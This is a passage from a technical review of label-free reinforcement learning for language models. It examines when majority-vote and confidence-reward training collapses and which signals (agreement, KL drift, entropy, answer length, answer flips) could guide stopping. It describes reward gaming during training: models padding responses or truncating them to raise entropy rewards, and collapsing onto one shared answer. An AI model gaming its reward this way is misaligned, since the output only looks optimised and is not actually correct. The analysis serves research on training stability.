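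The decline may also have ended more abruptly than these curves show. Reward accuracy stayed above 40% throughout the 260 steps, but in a separate comparison of models, He and colleagues found that the same model's reward accuracy fell below 1% at step 280. Either the final fall took about 20 steps, or the two runs used different settings. For someone who saves a checkpoint every 100 steps, a 20-step fall is the safer assumption, because it could happen entirely between two checkpoints.

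### The settings that moved the date

To find out whether better settings would prevent the collapse, He and colleagues varied four of them for majority voting and four confidence rewards:

- the sampling temperature,
- the mini-batch size,
- the strength of the KL penalty,
- the number of rollouts.

Mini-batch size and the number of rollouts strongly affected when training degraded, though nearly all settings degraded eventually. The team then combined the most stable settings and trained for longer. That run collapsed at around 1,000 steps, or roughly four passes through the data.

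The mini-batch size is the number of questions that contribute to one parameter update. If a step covers 64 questions, a mini-batch of 64 gives one update and a mini-batch of 1 gives 64. Small mini-batches therefore let the model change much more within a single step. Across the seven models that He and colleagues tested, reward accuracy took a total of 1,363 steps to fall below 1% under the default settings and 662 with mini-batches of 1.

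The step at which a run peaks or collapses means little without details of the training setup. Shafayat and colleagues' model peaked at 400 to 600 steps, and He and colleagues' most stable run collapsed at 1,000. These figures come from different models, numbers of rollouts and update rules, so neither can serve as a fixed stopping time for a third run.

The collapse also came earlier with 32 rollouts than with 8. A likely reason is that a larger vote identifies the model's most probable answer more reliably, so successive updates on a question push in the same direction instead of partly cancelling. But a larger vote also makes fewer mistakes when the correct answer has a narrow lead, which should help accuracy. Which effect is stronger probably depends on the model and the questions, so it would be rash to use fewer rollouts just to delay collapse.

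The KL penalty did not prevent collapse in either study. A penalty discourages drift but does not limit it, so training will still increase drift when the gain in agreement outweighs the penalty. Stopping at a fixed KL value is stricter because the limit applies however large the gain in reward.

He et al. conclude that the settings affect when a run collapses but not whether it does. Their sweep supports this well for large sets of hard questions. The conclusion goes too far for label-free training in general, because some runs in both studies never collapsed within the steps allowed.

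### High agreement without collapse

The clearest of these cases come from an experiment that varied the size of the training set. He et al. drew random subsets of DAPO-17k and trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on each for 600 steps, with 32 questions per step. Every run therefore processed 19,200 questions, counting repeats, and the runs differed only in how often they repeated questions.

| Questions in the set | Passes through the set | Outcome after 600 steps |
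|---|---|---|
| 32 | 600 | Stable |
| 128 | 150 | Stable |
| 512 | 37.5 | Collapse |
| 2,048 | 9.4 | Collapse |
| 8,192 | 2.3 | Collapse |
| 16,384 | 1.2 | Collapse |

The team repeated the runs on the three smallest training sets with three random seeds. The runs on 32 questions never collapsed, and the runs on 512 always did. The threshold for collapse with this model and these settings is therefore between 32 and 512 questions, and probably above 128. This pattern fits Ding's account, in which questions settle before a shared push can grow.

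With 32 questions, agreement quickly approached 1 and accuracy on those questions held up. But accuracy on the training questions stayed below 30% in all of the runs, so at full agreement the model must have settled on wrong answers to more than two thirds of them. "Stable" here means that training did no further damage, but the model can still be locked into many wrong answers. He and colleagues found no collapse even with 32 questions chosen because their majority answers were wrong.

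The same run also shows a weakness of reward accuracy as a measure. At full agreement, reward accuracy equals true accuracy, so it too must have ended below 30%, although it usually starts much higher. Reward accuracy can therefore fall a long way even when true accuracy never falls, and a trainer who uses labels only to compute reward accuracy could misjudge when the run peaked.

He et al. found a similar pattern when they trained directly on a test set, comparing 600 steps on the 40 questions of AMC 2023 with 600 steps on DAPO-17k. On AMC 2023, agreement and accuracy rose and then levelled off, while DAPO-17k again produced a rise and a fall. Training on AMC 2023 also improved accuracy on AIME 2024. This is the only sign that the benefit went beyond the 40 training questions, and it is weak because accuracy on AIME 2024 never reached 8%, or about two and a half of its 30 questions.

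Shafayat and colleagues also saw no collapse when they trained on the 30 questions of AIME 2024. Agreement came close to 1 and accuracy levelled off. They report that the outputs had narrowed to a single response for nearly every prompt, presumably one per question rather than one shared by all, because accuracy remained high.

Large sets can be safe too, if the questions are easy enough. Shafayat and colleagues trained for three full passes on the easiest third of DAPO, close to 6,000 questions. They chose one subset by how often the base model was right and another by how often its rollouts agreed, which needs no labels. Neither subset led to collapse, and accuracy was about the same as when training with true answers on all of DAPO. They looked more closely at the run on the subset chosen by correctness, where agreement rose very quickly to nearly 1 and then settled around 0.9.

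They suggest that such high agreement leaves little to learn from. This is partly right, but at 0.9 the training signal is weaker but still present, and they expect that a long enough run could still collapse. Ding's analysis offers a second reason, which is that questions with wide leads damp a common push instead of amplifying it.

The 7B model also trained stably on MATH-12K, a set of 12,000 mostly easier problems, and through ten passes over the AIME papers from 1983 to 2023. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also trained stably on MATH-12K and the easy part of DAPO, but had mixed results on the AIME papers and collapsed on the full DAPO set. So the number of questions alone does not determine the outcome. A 1.7B model trained by He and colleagues failed on 512 random DAPO questions, while a 7B mathematics model trained stably on more than ten times as many easy ones.

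### Stopping when agreement passes a threshold

A rule that stops training as soon as agreement reaches 0.9 would not have triggered in the first 260 steps of He and colleagues' run on DAPO-17k, although accuracy was already falling. On the easy third of DAPO, the same rule would have triggered early in a healthy run that was still going to improve.

Lowering the threshold doesn't help. It would have to be below 0.6 to catch the decline in the 1.7B model, and agreement in the healthy runs also passes through that value as it rises. No single threshold works for all of these runs, because the level of agreement depends at least as much on how hard the questions are for the model as on whether training has started to harm it.

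Stopping on a false alarm saves computing time and loses little accuracy when the set is very small, because training has nearly ended on its own by the time agreement reaches 1 on 32 questions. However, neither study supports using a fixed threshold to find the accuracy peak, and a fixed threshold isn't a dependable alarm either.

A threshold set relative to the run's starting agreement, to allow for hard questions, would have the same problem, because successful majority-vote training also produces a large rise in agreement. The healthy runs on 32 questions and on AMC 2023 went from the model's usual scattered answers to near-complete agreement.

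### Stopping when agreement jumps

A sudden rise in agreement is more informative. In Shafayat and colleagues' run, agreement jumped as accuracy dropped, well after accuracy had peaked. A rule based on this jump can therefore detect the collapse but can't identify the peak. It would still have been valuable, because it would have prevented the trainer from keeping a model that answers 1 to everything.

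The false alarms come from the start of training. In the runs on 32 questions and on the easy third of DAPO, agreement climbed steeply at first because the model was settling on the answers it already gave most often. A detector that uses only the slope would stop these runs. It could instead ignore this first phase and respond only to a jump that follows a plateau, but then someone has to decide how long the first phase lasts. Agreement on a small set can finish climbing within a few dozen steps, whereas on DAPO-17k it was still rising after a full pass through the data.

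The other remedy is to require that KL divergence jump at the same time as agreement. On the easy third of DAPO, agreement rose quickly but KL divergence stayed close to its level in training with true answers. On the full set, both jumped. Requiring both would have separated these runs correctly. The condition makes sense because it detects when the model's outputs agree with each other but differ from what it would have written before training.

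The combined rule can still miss a gradual decline. In the first pass of He and colleagues' run, agreement rose while accuracy fell, with no comparable break between a healthy phase and a failing one. A trainer who waited for a jump would have kept training throughout the decline and stopped only if the final collapse produced a jump.

### Stopping at a KL limit

KL divergence ranked the runs correctly in both studies. In Shafayat et al.'s runs, it was lowest with true answers, slightly higher on the easy third of DAPO, and much higher on the full set. He et al. measured 0.057 after 600 steps on 32 questions and about twice as much on 512. They think this suggests that training on a small set changes the model locally, while training on a large set shifts its behaviour on all questions.

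A limit of 0.08 would have separated the stable run from the collapsed one, but it was chosen after seeing the outcome, and a factor of two is a narrow margin. The comparison also gives no evidence that the 512-question run crossed 0.08 near its accuracy peak, so the limit could have stopped that run too early or too late.

The unit of the reported KL limit, 0.057, is also a problem. Average agreement on DAPO-17k began below 0.6, so by the $-\ln p_0$ formula, full agreement on a typical subset implies a KL divergence of at least about 0.5 over whole responses. The reported limit is about a ninth of that, so it must be an average per token, even though the formula He and colleagues give is for whole responses. Over a 500-token response, 0.057 per token adds up to about 28. A program that sums KL over tokens and uses 0.057 as its limit would therefore stop training almost immediately.

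A per-token average can also hide drift. If the model starts to pad its responses with repeated phrases, the starting model also assigns the repetitions high probability, so these tokens add little to the total. The average could fall while the responses get worse. This matters most for the entropy rewards, which encourage padding.

False alarms are likely on hard questions. By the same formula, making a majority answer unanimous takes almost four times as much KL divergence when it starts with 10% of the votes as when it starts with 55%. A fixed limit on KL divergence would therefore stop training much earlier on the way to unanimity for the weaker majority, whether or not its answer was right. Useful learning also moves the model away from its starting point, even when the rewards come from an answer key. A trainer could allow for this by measuring the drift of a run trained with true answers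 on similar material, but that requires labels.

A drift limit set well above the values seen in known healthy runs is still a sensible precaution, because it would catch collapse in which the text itself breaks down. On this evidence, it gives a better warning of collapse than agreement alone. As far as anyone has shown, the KL value at the peak differs too little from the values before and after it to identify the peak without labels.

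After an alarm, the trainer has to choose an older checkpoint, and the choice depends on the lag between the accuracy peak and the jump. Neither team gives a figure for that lag. In Shafayat and colleagues' run, accuracy peaked at about 400 to 600 steps and the outputs were unusable from step 1,200, which leaves a wide range of checkpoints to choose from. Going back to the last checkpoint before the jump would avoid the collapse but would not recover any accuracy lost between the peak and the jump.

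## Training runs checked against hidden labels: entropy and answer length

Token entropy and answer length usually start to change within the first few dozen steps, so they might help a trainer choose a checkpoint after a jump in agreement and KL divergence. Their meaning depends on the reward. Shorter answers are normal at the start of majority-vote training, but a sudden drop in length can mean that the run has failed if the reward is for low entropy.

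### Five rewards on one model

He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k with five rewards, one per run, and tuned the settings separately for each. The runs again covered one pass through the data. Three of the rewards were majority voting, self-certainty and sequence probability. The other two reward low entropy. Token-level entropy is the low-token-entropy reward introduced earlier, while trajectory-level entropy uses only the tokens that the model actually wrote. For a response $y$ with $|y|$ tokens, the reward is their average log-probability:

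$$r = \frac{1}{|y|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y|}\log \pi(y_t)$$

Here $\pi(y_t)$ is the probability that the model gave to token $t$, given everything before it.

Accuracy declined most slowly with majority voting and self-certainty, and neither run collapsed. The other three runs produced the degenerate text described earlier, which was too short with sequence probability and repetitive with both entropy rewards. Token entropy fell in all three, so a trainer who watched only entropy could not have told these failures apart, but answer length fell with sequence probability and rose with the entropy rewards.

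Self-certainty looks safe in this comparison partly because it changed the model so little. In the tuning runs, He and colleagues found that the model trained with it neither collapsed nor improved much, however many rollouts they used. Across mini-batch sizes, the model's responses stayed at roughly 900 to 1,300 tokens and its accuracy on AMC 2023 at roughly 28% to 32%. Some runs with the entropy rewards reached about 6,000 tokens per response, not far from the limit of 7,168.

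High entropy does not show that training is going well either. When the team raised the sampling temperature to 1.2 for self-certainty, token entropy stayed high throughout, but accuracy was lower than at 1.0. A rule that stops training when entropy gets too low would not have stopped that run.

### How each formula affects length

Sequence probability shrinks with every token, and the effect is large at realistic lengths. Suppose the average log-probability is −0.1 per token. A 400-token response then has probability $e^{-40}$ and a 500-token response has probability $e^{-50}$, so the shorter one is about 22,000 times as probable. The ratio is the same whether the extra 100 tokens are filler or a check that would have caught a mistake.

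He and colleagues suggest that dividing by length would probably reduce this bias. In the example, both responses would then score −0.1. But the average log-probability is the trajectory-level entropy reward, which led to repetition in the same comparison. Dividing by length removes the preference for short answers but rewards padding.

The gain from padding is easy to calculate. Take a response of $n$ tokens with average entropy $h$, and add $m$ predictable tokens with average entropy $\varepsilon$. The new average is

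$$\frac{nh + m\varepsilon}{n+m}$$

If a response has 500 tokens of reasoning with an average entropy of 0.5, followed by 1,500 repeated tokens at 0.02, its average entropy per token is 0.14. The repetition raises the token-level entropy reward from −0.5 to −0.14, although the reasoning is unchanged. Only the limit on response length stops further repetition from raising the reward.

The model can also improve its average by leaving out the 500 tokens of reasoning and writing only a few predictable tokens. The average is then 0.02, which is even better. An entropy reward can therefore favour very short responses as well as very long ones, and the formula alone doesn't determine which a run will end with.

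Both outcomes have occurred. *No Free Lunch* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, not the team behind *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*) trained several Qwen models on 7,500 MATH problems with self-certainty and the same two entropy rewards. Some runs collapsed, with very large gradients and a sudden, drastic fall in response length. All the collapsed runs in its results used an entropy reward. On Qwen2.5-3B, the trajectory-level run had collapsed by step 20 and the token-level run by step 40. A check on length would need a lower limit to catch these failures and an upper limit to catch the repetition that He and colleagues saw.

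Self-certainty is also averaged over tokens, so its formula doesn't obviously rule out padding. He and colleagues say it declines slowly because pushing predictions away from a uniform distribution is less aggressive than maximising probability directly. That may be right, but it is an interpretation of the runs and doesn't follow from the formula, so anyone using self-certainty should still monitor answer length.

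### Shorter reasoning under majority voting

The majority-vote reward depends only on the final answer, so any effect on response length must be indirect. In *Evolving Language Models without Labels*, Zhou, Liang and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B-Base and Qwen3-8B-Base with majority voting on the MATH training set, MATH-500 and AIME 2024. With each question set, token entropy and response length fell sharply at the start and stayed low for the rest of training.

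They also measured pass@n, the chance that at least one of $n$ sampled responses is right. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, and it can rise while pass@n for larger $n$ falls. For example, if a model is right 60% of the time on one question and 10% of the time on another, pass@1 averages 35%. With 16 samples, the chance of at least one right answer is almost 100% on the first question and 81% on the second, so pass@16 averages about 91%. If training makes the model always give the right answer to the first question and the same wrong answer to the second, both measures become 50%, which is a rise of 15 points in accuracy and a fall of 41 points in pass@16.

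After majority-vote training, pass@1 was higher than in the starting model in 28 of 30 comparisons, and pass@16 was lower in 24. The comparisons cover every combination of two model sizes, three training sets and five benchmarks.

The 4B model trained on AIME 2024 is the most extreme case. On those 30 questions, pass@1 rose from 10.0% to 16.7%, and pass@16 fell from 32.4% to the same 16.7%. The two values can be equal only if the model gets each question always right or always wrong, so after training it was always right on 5 questions and always wrong on the other 25, including about 5 that the starting model would have solved at least once in 16 attempts. On AIME 2025, which it had not trained on, pass@1 fell from 5.5% to 4.6% and pass@16 from 30.0% to 18.5%.

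The choice of stopping rule therefore depends on how the model will be used. A trainer who will sample one response per question may be happy with a run that has lost most of its variety. One who plans to sample 16 and check them with a separate verifier would probably want to stop much earlier. Measuring pass@16 requires labels, and the closest label-free substitute is within-question answer entropy. It can show that the model has stopped producing alternatives, but not whether the right answer was among them.

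Zhou and colleagues proposed EVOL-RL, a method meant to preserve the variety. Responses with the majority answer still get higher rewards than all others, but within each group a response gets a higher reward if its reasoning differs from the rest. The method also adds a bonus for token entropy and allows larger updates towards rare, highly rewarded responses.

At first, its entropy and length fell as they did under plain majority voting. Then both recovered, and accuracy on AIME 2025 began to climb. For the 4B model trained on MATH-500, pass@1 on AIME 2025 ended at 16.1%, compared with 7.2% under majority voting alone.

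A rule that stopped at the early fall in entropy or length would have ended this run before most of its improvement. Zhou and colleagues report that accuracy was about the same under both methods until the fall reversed, so stopping early would have lost about 9 points of accuracy. The method rewards entropy directly, so entropy would probably have recovered somewhat even if accuracy had stayed flat. Its later rise is therefore not independent evidence that entropy tracks accuracy.

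### Early gains from answer format

Accuracy rises early in training while answers get shorter and entropy falls, and Zhang and colleagues attribute much of this early gain to formatting. A checker usually looks for the final answer in a marked box and counts a response that never reaches the box as wrong, even if the reasoning contains the right answer. To separate formatting failures from wrong answers, they examined Qwen2.5-3B's responses to MATH-500 at three points in training.

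| Training step | Right answer, right format | Right answer, wrong format | All right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 260 | 31 | 291 |
| 20 | 288 | 1 | 289 |
| 40 | 261 | 0 | 261 |

The paper gives the last total as 235, but that seems to be a swapped entry, since the counts add up to 261, which matches the 52.6% accuracy reported elsewhere in the paper.

Measured accuracy rose to its peak at step 20 because the model learned to put more of its right answers in the box. The number of right answers did not increase. After step 20, better formatting could add almost nothing, and the loss of 28 right answers became visible in measured accuracy. A more lenient checker that found answers outside the box would have put the peak at step 0. Comparisons between a label-free signal and the accuracy peak can therefore depend on how the checker treats format.

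Zhang and colleagues give an example of how a base model failed before training. Asked to find a product of eight sines, Qwen3-1.7B got the right answer, 9/256, after about 2,900 tokens. It then began to check the answer with another method and reached the length limit without boxing it. After 40 training steps with the token-level entropy reward, the same model solved the problem in a few lines.

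The share of responses with a readable final answer can be measured without labels, and majority voting already requires extracting the answers. In the Qwen2.5-3B run, this share rose from 86% to over 99% in the first 20 steps, and accuracy was highest at step 20 among the steps measured. The share leveling off near 100% could therefore mark the point where the easy gains end and accuracy peaks. But the evidence is weak because it comes from one model checked every 20 steps. The marker would also be useless for a model that formats its answers well from the start, and it could stop a run too early if the model was learning more than format.

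Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, a small model already specialised in mathematics, kept improving when trained on self-certainty. Its accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 53.2% to 63.0% in the first 20 steps and reached 67.0% at step 80. Zhang and colleagues think that models with strong knowledge of a subject can do well with less deliberation.

### Later losses and transitional words

They attribute the decline to the loss of what they call transitional words, a list of 14 that includes "but", "wait", "if", "check", "maybe" and "alternatively". The model is usually uncertain where these words appear, because the reasoning could go several ways. A reward for confidence therefore makes them rarer, and the model reconsiders less often.

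Another example asks for the remainder when a polynomial of degree ten is divided by $x^2-1$. At step 40 of training with the token-level entropy reward, Qwen3-1.7B reached the right answer, $-13x+3$, by a short and correct method. At step 80 it used a different method, also short and valid, but computed 5 + 7 − 12 − 8 − 5 as −5 instead of −13 and boxed the result without checking. Neither response is long or hesitant, so length would not distinguish them.

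The word counts fit this explanation only in part. Under self-certainty, the frequency of transitional words in Qwen2.5-3B's responses fell from 0.007 to 0.004 in the first 20 steps, while measured accuracy was rising. In the next 20 steps, accuracy dropped, but the frequency fell only to 0.003. In Qwen3-4B, accuracy fell between steps 20 and 80 from 57.1% to 52.2% on MATH-500 and from 89.6% to 86.2% on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Lost words can't explain that decline, because their frequency was 0.044 at both steps. An experiment that kept the words from disappearing and then measured accuracy would be a better test than counting them.

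The word count shares entropy's weakness as a signal. It falls fastest when the run is doing well, and its level differs roughly eightfold between models. He et al. object more broadly that the account describes how confidence rewards change the model's output but can't predict when the change will help or hurt. They also report that higher entropy at the start of training was not associated with better results.

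### Why falling entropy is ambiguous

The ambiguity has a simple mathematical reason. Zhang and colleagues use a known approximation for how one update changes entropy. It assumes a simplified model with a separate score $\theta_a$ for each possible choice $a$, where a higher score makes the choice more probable:

$$\Delta H \approx -\,\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log \pi(a),\ \Delta\theta_a\big)$$

Here $\Delta\theta_a$ is the change in the score, and the covariance is taken over choices sampled from the model. When training raises the scores of choices that were already probable, the covariance is positive and entropy falls. Entropy rises when training favours improbable choices. The formula has no term for whether a choice is correct.

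Confidence rewards make the covariance positive almost by construction. Training with an answer key also makes it positive when the right answer is already the more probable one. In both cases entropy falls and accuracy can rise.

Training with true answers and training by majority vote affect entropy differently when the model's most likely answer is wrong. Suppose the model gives a wrong answer with probability 0.8 and the right one with probability 0.2, which is an answer entropy of 0.72 bits. Training with true answers makes the right answer more likely, so entropy rises to 1 bit, when the two are equally likely, and then falls. Majority voting makes the wrong answer even more likely, so entropy falls from the start. This may partly explain why token entropy fell faster under majority voting than with true answers in the runs of He and colleagues. To use the difference as a warning, though,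 a trainer would need a run with true answers for comparison.

Training with an answer key can even make falling entropy look like a good sign. Zhang and colleagues quote a formula that Cui and colleagues fitted to such runs, in which accuracy $R$ depends on entropy $H$ as

$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

With positive $a$, accuracy is highest when entropy reaches zero. Someone who applied this relationship to a label-free run would conclude that accuracy was still rising when it was falling.

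The entropy curve also adds little information beyond the reward curve when the reward is based on confidence. With token-level entropy as the reward, the mean reward is the entropy with its sign reversed. Zhang and colleagues found that entropy fell steadily with all three of their rewards and that the reward followed nearly the same trend. Agreement likewise adds little beyond the reward curve under majority voting.

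When entropy falls steadily, a single threshold also gives only one stopping step, but accuracy can peak at different steps on different benchmarks. In the run that trained Qwen3-4B with the token-level reward, accuracy was highest at step 20 on AIME 2025, step 40 on GSM8K and step 60 on MATH-500. By step 60, the AIME score had dropped from 61.5% to 38.5%, though part of that drop may be noise because the score changes in increments of one question in 26.

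### When token entropy rises and answer entropy falls

In shared-answer collapse, the two kinds of entropy can separate completely. The final answer is part of the response, so the uncertainty about a whole response to one question splits into two parts:

$$H(\text{response}) = H(\text{answer}) + H(\text{wording} \mid \text{answer})$$

Average token entropy can be high even when every vote is unanimous, because majority voting rewards agreement on the answer and ignores the wording. For example, if every response contains 200 tokens with 3 bits of uncertainty each and then gives the answer 1, the wording contributes 600 bits of entropy and the answer contributes none.

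The covariance formula suggests how training could get there. Ordinary reasoning gives different answers to different questions, and on hard questions different answers in each rollout, while text unrelated to the question can end in the same number every time. Once that number starts to win votes, the reward goes to responses whose wording was improbable for the starting model, so the covariance turns negative and token entropy rises. This sequence is a deduction, not a measurement, but it would explain the near-random text that Shafayat and colleagues found after their run collapsed.

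He and colleagues' runs with different mini-batch sizes give some indirect support. At the default size of 64, token entropy under majority voting stays at or below roughly 1.25, but the plotted values across all runs reach about 5. All the runs began from the same model, so entropy must have risen several-fold in at least one run with a smaller mini-batch. With a mini-batch of 1, the model collapsed within 20 steps. High token entropy doesn't prove that answers were shared across questions, so the trainer has to check cross-question answer entropy as well.

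A reward for low token entropy should not produce this pattern, because random wording would lower the reward. If a run with this reward converges on one answer, its wording should become predictable too. A late rise in token entropy is therefore a plausible warning sign under majority voting, but under an entropy reward it would mean that the optimiser is failing to increase the reward.

### Entropy and length as stopping signals

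The table combines the directions of change that He et al., Zhang et al. and Zhou et al. report. "Answer entropy" means entropy within a question, and an empty cell means that these runs provide no direction. Zhou et al. do not say when accuracy peaked, so the answer lengths for majority voting are from early and late training instead.

| Reward | Token entropy before peak | Token entropy after peak | Answer entropy before peak | Answer entropy after peak | Length before peak | Length after peak |
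|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | Falls | Stays low, but may rise in shared-answer collapse | Falls | Falls further | Falls | Stays short |
| Self-certainty | Falls | Falls | | | Falls | |
| Low entropy, either form | Falls | Falls | | | Falls | Grows through repetition or drops suddenly |
| Sequence probability | | Falls | | | | Falls |
| True answers, no peak seen | Falls | | | | | |

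Where both cells for token entropy or answer entropy are filled, entropy usually moves in the same direction before and after the peak. A threshold would therefore have to use the level of entropy or how fast it changes, and both depend on the model, the temperature and the questions. None of the three teams tested such a threshold as a stopping rule, so their runs provide no figures for lead time or false alarms.

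Answer length is more useful, but mainly as a warning sign. Length normally falls early in training, so a sensible baseline is the length after it levels off, rather than at step 0. A large change from that baseline in either direction is a reason to read the responses. Growth can come from longer reasoning or from padding, and counting repeated phrases is an easy way to tell which. The share of responses that hit the length limit is also easy to log, and should fall early in training as the model learns to finish its answers. A later rise under an entropy reward probably means the model is repeating itself.

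The trainer has to check entropy and answer length at every step. With the token-level reward, Qwen2.5-3B was still above its starting accuracy on MATH-500 and GSM8K at step 20, but the run had collapsed by step 40. Checks and checkpoints every 50 steps would have missed the period of improved accuracy.

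## Tracking single questions: answer flips and confident error

The signals in the runs above were averages over many questions. An average can hold steady while a model starts to fail questions it used to answer correctly, as long as it improves equally on others. Lin and colleagues looked for such losses by tracking every question through training. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B by majority vote on four benchmarks (AIME 2024, AIME 2025, AMC and MATH-500) and used the hidden answers to record how often each model got each question right.

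The paper's main result is that the models got worse on 21.6% of questions and newly learned only 0.7%. The worst case was Llama on MATH-500. It got worse on 53.8% of the questions, even though its average accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%.

### What counts as degraded

The counts depend on how Lin and colleagues define their categories. They compare a question's initial accuracy, averaged over the first three checkpoints, with its final accuracy, averaged over the last five.

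| Category | Initial accuracy | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Always Right | At least 70% | At least 60% |
| Degraded | At least 50% | More than 20 points below initial |
| Learned | Below 15% | At least 50% |
| Marginal Degraded | 15% to 70% | More than 15 points below initial |
| Marginal Stable | 15% to 70% | At most 15 points below initial |
| Always Wrong | Below 15% | Below 50% |

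The condition for Learned is stricter than the one for Degraded. A fall of a little over 20 points is enough for Degraded, but a Learned question has to climb from below 15% to at least 50%, so a question that goes from 20% to 100% counts as Marginal Stable. The categories also overlap. A question that falls from 90% to 65% meets the conditions for both Degraded and Stable Always Right, although the right answer still wins the vote comfortably.

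These definitions may exaggerate the ratio of 31 degraded questions to each learned one. They make little difference in the Llama run on MATH-500, because the other five categories cover 99.6% of the questions, leaving only 0.4% for Marginal Stable.

The overall figure of 21.6% depends heavily on that one run. It is consistent with a pooled count over MATH-500 and AIME 2025, the two benchmarks named in the paper's introduction. Three models with 530 questions each make 1,590 cases, and 21.6% of those is about 343. Llama on MATH-500 accounts for 269 of the 343. On the same benchmark, Qwen2.5-7B degraded on 13.8% of questions and Qwen3-4B on 0.8%.

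The Llama figures are also hard to reconcile with one another. Accuracy on the degraded questions fell by 63 points on average, which lowers accuracy over the whole benchmark by 34 points, and gains in the other categories offset only a fraction of a point. Given the category limits, final accuracy could be at most about 31%, but the reported figure is 52.1%. The gap is smaller for Qwen2.5-7B, where the maximum is 74% and the reported figure is 81.0%.

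The two sets of numbers may come from different checkpoints or different ways of sampling, but Lin and colleagues don't reconcile them. Llama probably got worse on many questions. But if it got worse on more than half, the gains from sharpening on the rest are too small to explain why average accuracy held up.

### Why flips stop before accuracy falls

Lin and colleagues propose the flip rate, the share of the last $W$ steps at which a question's majority answer changed, as an early warning of these losses. They use $W=5$ and a threshold of 0.3, so a question exceeds the threshold when its majority answer changes at two or more of the last five steps. With 8 questions per batch, each MATH-500 question presumably comes up once per pass through the data, so its last five steps would span five passes, or a sixth of the run.

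For their training curves, Lin and colleagues also compute the share of questions in a batch whose majority answer has just changed. In the Llama run on AMC, this share rose sharply early on, while the right answer was still winning the vote on more than 31% of questions. The share then fell, followed by accuracy. On MATH-500 the rise was slower, and the right answers had a chance of winning for about the first third of training. This period, which they call the Correct-Answer Extinction Window, was shorter on the two AIME sets.

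Their curves of correct votes cover only questions that ended as Degraded or Always Wrong, which they selected afterwards using the labels, so the right answer has to be losing by the end. The curves can show when the right answer starts to lose, but not how often a fall in the flip rate leads to that loss.

The flips might stop first because they quickly become rarer as the leading answer becomes more probable. Suppose two answers compete for 64 votes at each step, with a coin toss deciding ties. If both are equally likely, the majority answer changes at half of all steps. The rate falls to about a third when the leading answer has a probability of 0.55, a tenth at 0.60, and about a hundredth at 0.65.

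The flip rate is thus close to zero while more than a third of the rollouts still disagree with the majority. Training continues to shrink that minority. If the minority was right, accuracy keeps falling after the flips have stopped, so the flip rate serves as an early warning.

But if the majority was right, accuracy keeps rising after the flips have stopped. The flips are the same whether the majority was right or wrong, like the votes in the earlier example with two answer keys.

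The experiments support this. Accuracy curves for the three models stayed close together while flips were frequent and separated only after flips became less frequent. Qwen3-4B's average accuracy rose from 19.3% before training to 57.6% at the end. Stopping each run when its flip rate fell would probably have prevented much of this model's improvement.

A comparison on Qwen2.5-7B also weakens the link between flips and accuracy. Lin and colleagues plotted ordinary majority voting alongside several modified versions on AMC and MATH-500. The flip-rate curves differed sharply, but final accuracy was nearly the same. Lin and colleagues interpret the timing as causal evidence that controlling flips improves accuracy, but the modifications also changed the rewards and updates, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of flips.

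### Using past competition to judge a settled answer

Lin and colleagues use a question's history to separate harmful settling from harmless settling. If the question's flip rate has ever been above 0.3, they permanently mark it as one on which answers have competed. They reason that a question the model reliably gets right rarely has a serious rival answer, so a question that was contested and then settled is more likely to have settled wrongly. They treat a marked question as high-risk once it has five steps of history and its agreement rate averages more than 0.5 over the last five.

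This test can produce both false positives and false negatives. If 12 and 15 compete closely, the question gets the same mark whether the right or the wrong answer wins. A question on which the model gives the same wrong answer from the start never gets the mark, because its answer never flips.

The method treats questions of the second kind inconsistently. It leaves questions without past competition largely alone, on the grounds that the model's answers to them are probably right. But if agreement on such a question is high, another part of the method cuts its reward by 15% for a limited number of steps, on the grounds that the model is probably stuck on a wrong answer.

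Lin and colleagues report no error rate for this separation. They had the hidden labels, so they could have counted how many high-risk questions had a wrong majority and how many wrong lock-ins the test missed. The error rate would also vary greatly between models. Only 0.8% of Qwen3-4B's questions on MATH-500 degraded, so if the test had flagged 5% of the questions, at least five in six of those flagged would have been questions that didn't degrade.

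### Stopping question by question

Lin and colleagues tested skipping updates on high-risk questions while continuing to train on the rest, which amounts to stopping question by question. A single stopping step for a whole run has to suit both questions that settle early and questions that settle late. Separate stops could let the model keep the gains on one question without the losses on another.

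The program skips a high-risk question with probability 0.7, which leaves the question some chance of recovering. It never skips more than a quarter of the questions at one step, and it keeps recording votes on the ones it skips. The table gives average accuracy over the four benchmarks, in percent, with no other change to majority voting.

| Model | Before training | Majority voting | Majority voting with skipped updates |
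|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 17.3 | 24.1 | 26.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 36.3 | 42.3 | 43.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 19.3 | 57.6 | 59.0 |

Skipping helped in 10 of the 12 combinations of model and benchmark. But the averages across benchmarks give 30 AIME questions as much weight as 500 MATH questions. Most of Qwen2.5-7B's average gain comes from AIME 2025, where accuracy rose from 15.6% to 20.1%, or by a little over one question. The same model lost 1.2 points on AMC. Each result is an average of five runs, which makes it more credible, but the paper doesn't report how much the runs varied.

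The larger problem is that Lin and colleagues report no run that skipped the same number of questions at random. Skipping updates means training less, which can help by itself when a run has passed its peak. Without the random run, it is hard to tell how much of the gain came from choosing the right questions.

They also needed labels to choose the settings. On Qwen2.5-7B and MATH-500, they tried windows from 2 to 20 steps, and 5 gave the best accuracy. Shorter windows reacted to brief spikes in agreement, and longer ones reacted too late. Varying the flip-rate threshold in a related part of the method changed accuracy by up to 2.5 points, more than the 0.6 points that skipping gained on this benchmark. They acknowledge that settings tuned on one dataset may do harm on another. A trainer without labels could not retune them.

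Even at the best setting, Qwen2.5-7B had about 13 degraded questions on MATH-500 for every learned one. The full method also lowers rewards on unstable questions and gives a small reward to answers with a substantial minority of the votes. For Llama on MATH-500, it reduced the combined share of Degraded and Marginal Degraded questions from 60.2% to 28.0%. Yet accuracy rose only from 52.1% to 57.3%, which is another reason to be cautious about the category counts.

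Skipping a question's updates doesn't freeze its answer, because updates on other questions change the same parameters. The value of skipping therefore depends on how much training on a wrong answer to one question affects the answers to the others.

### Wrong answers in training and right answers elsewhere

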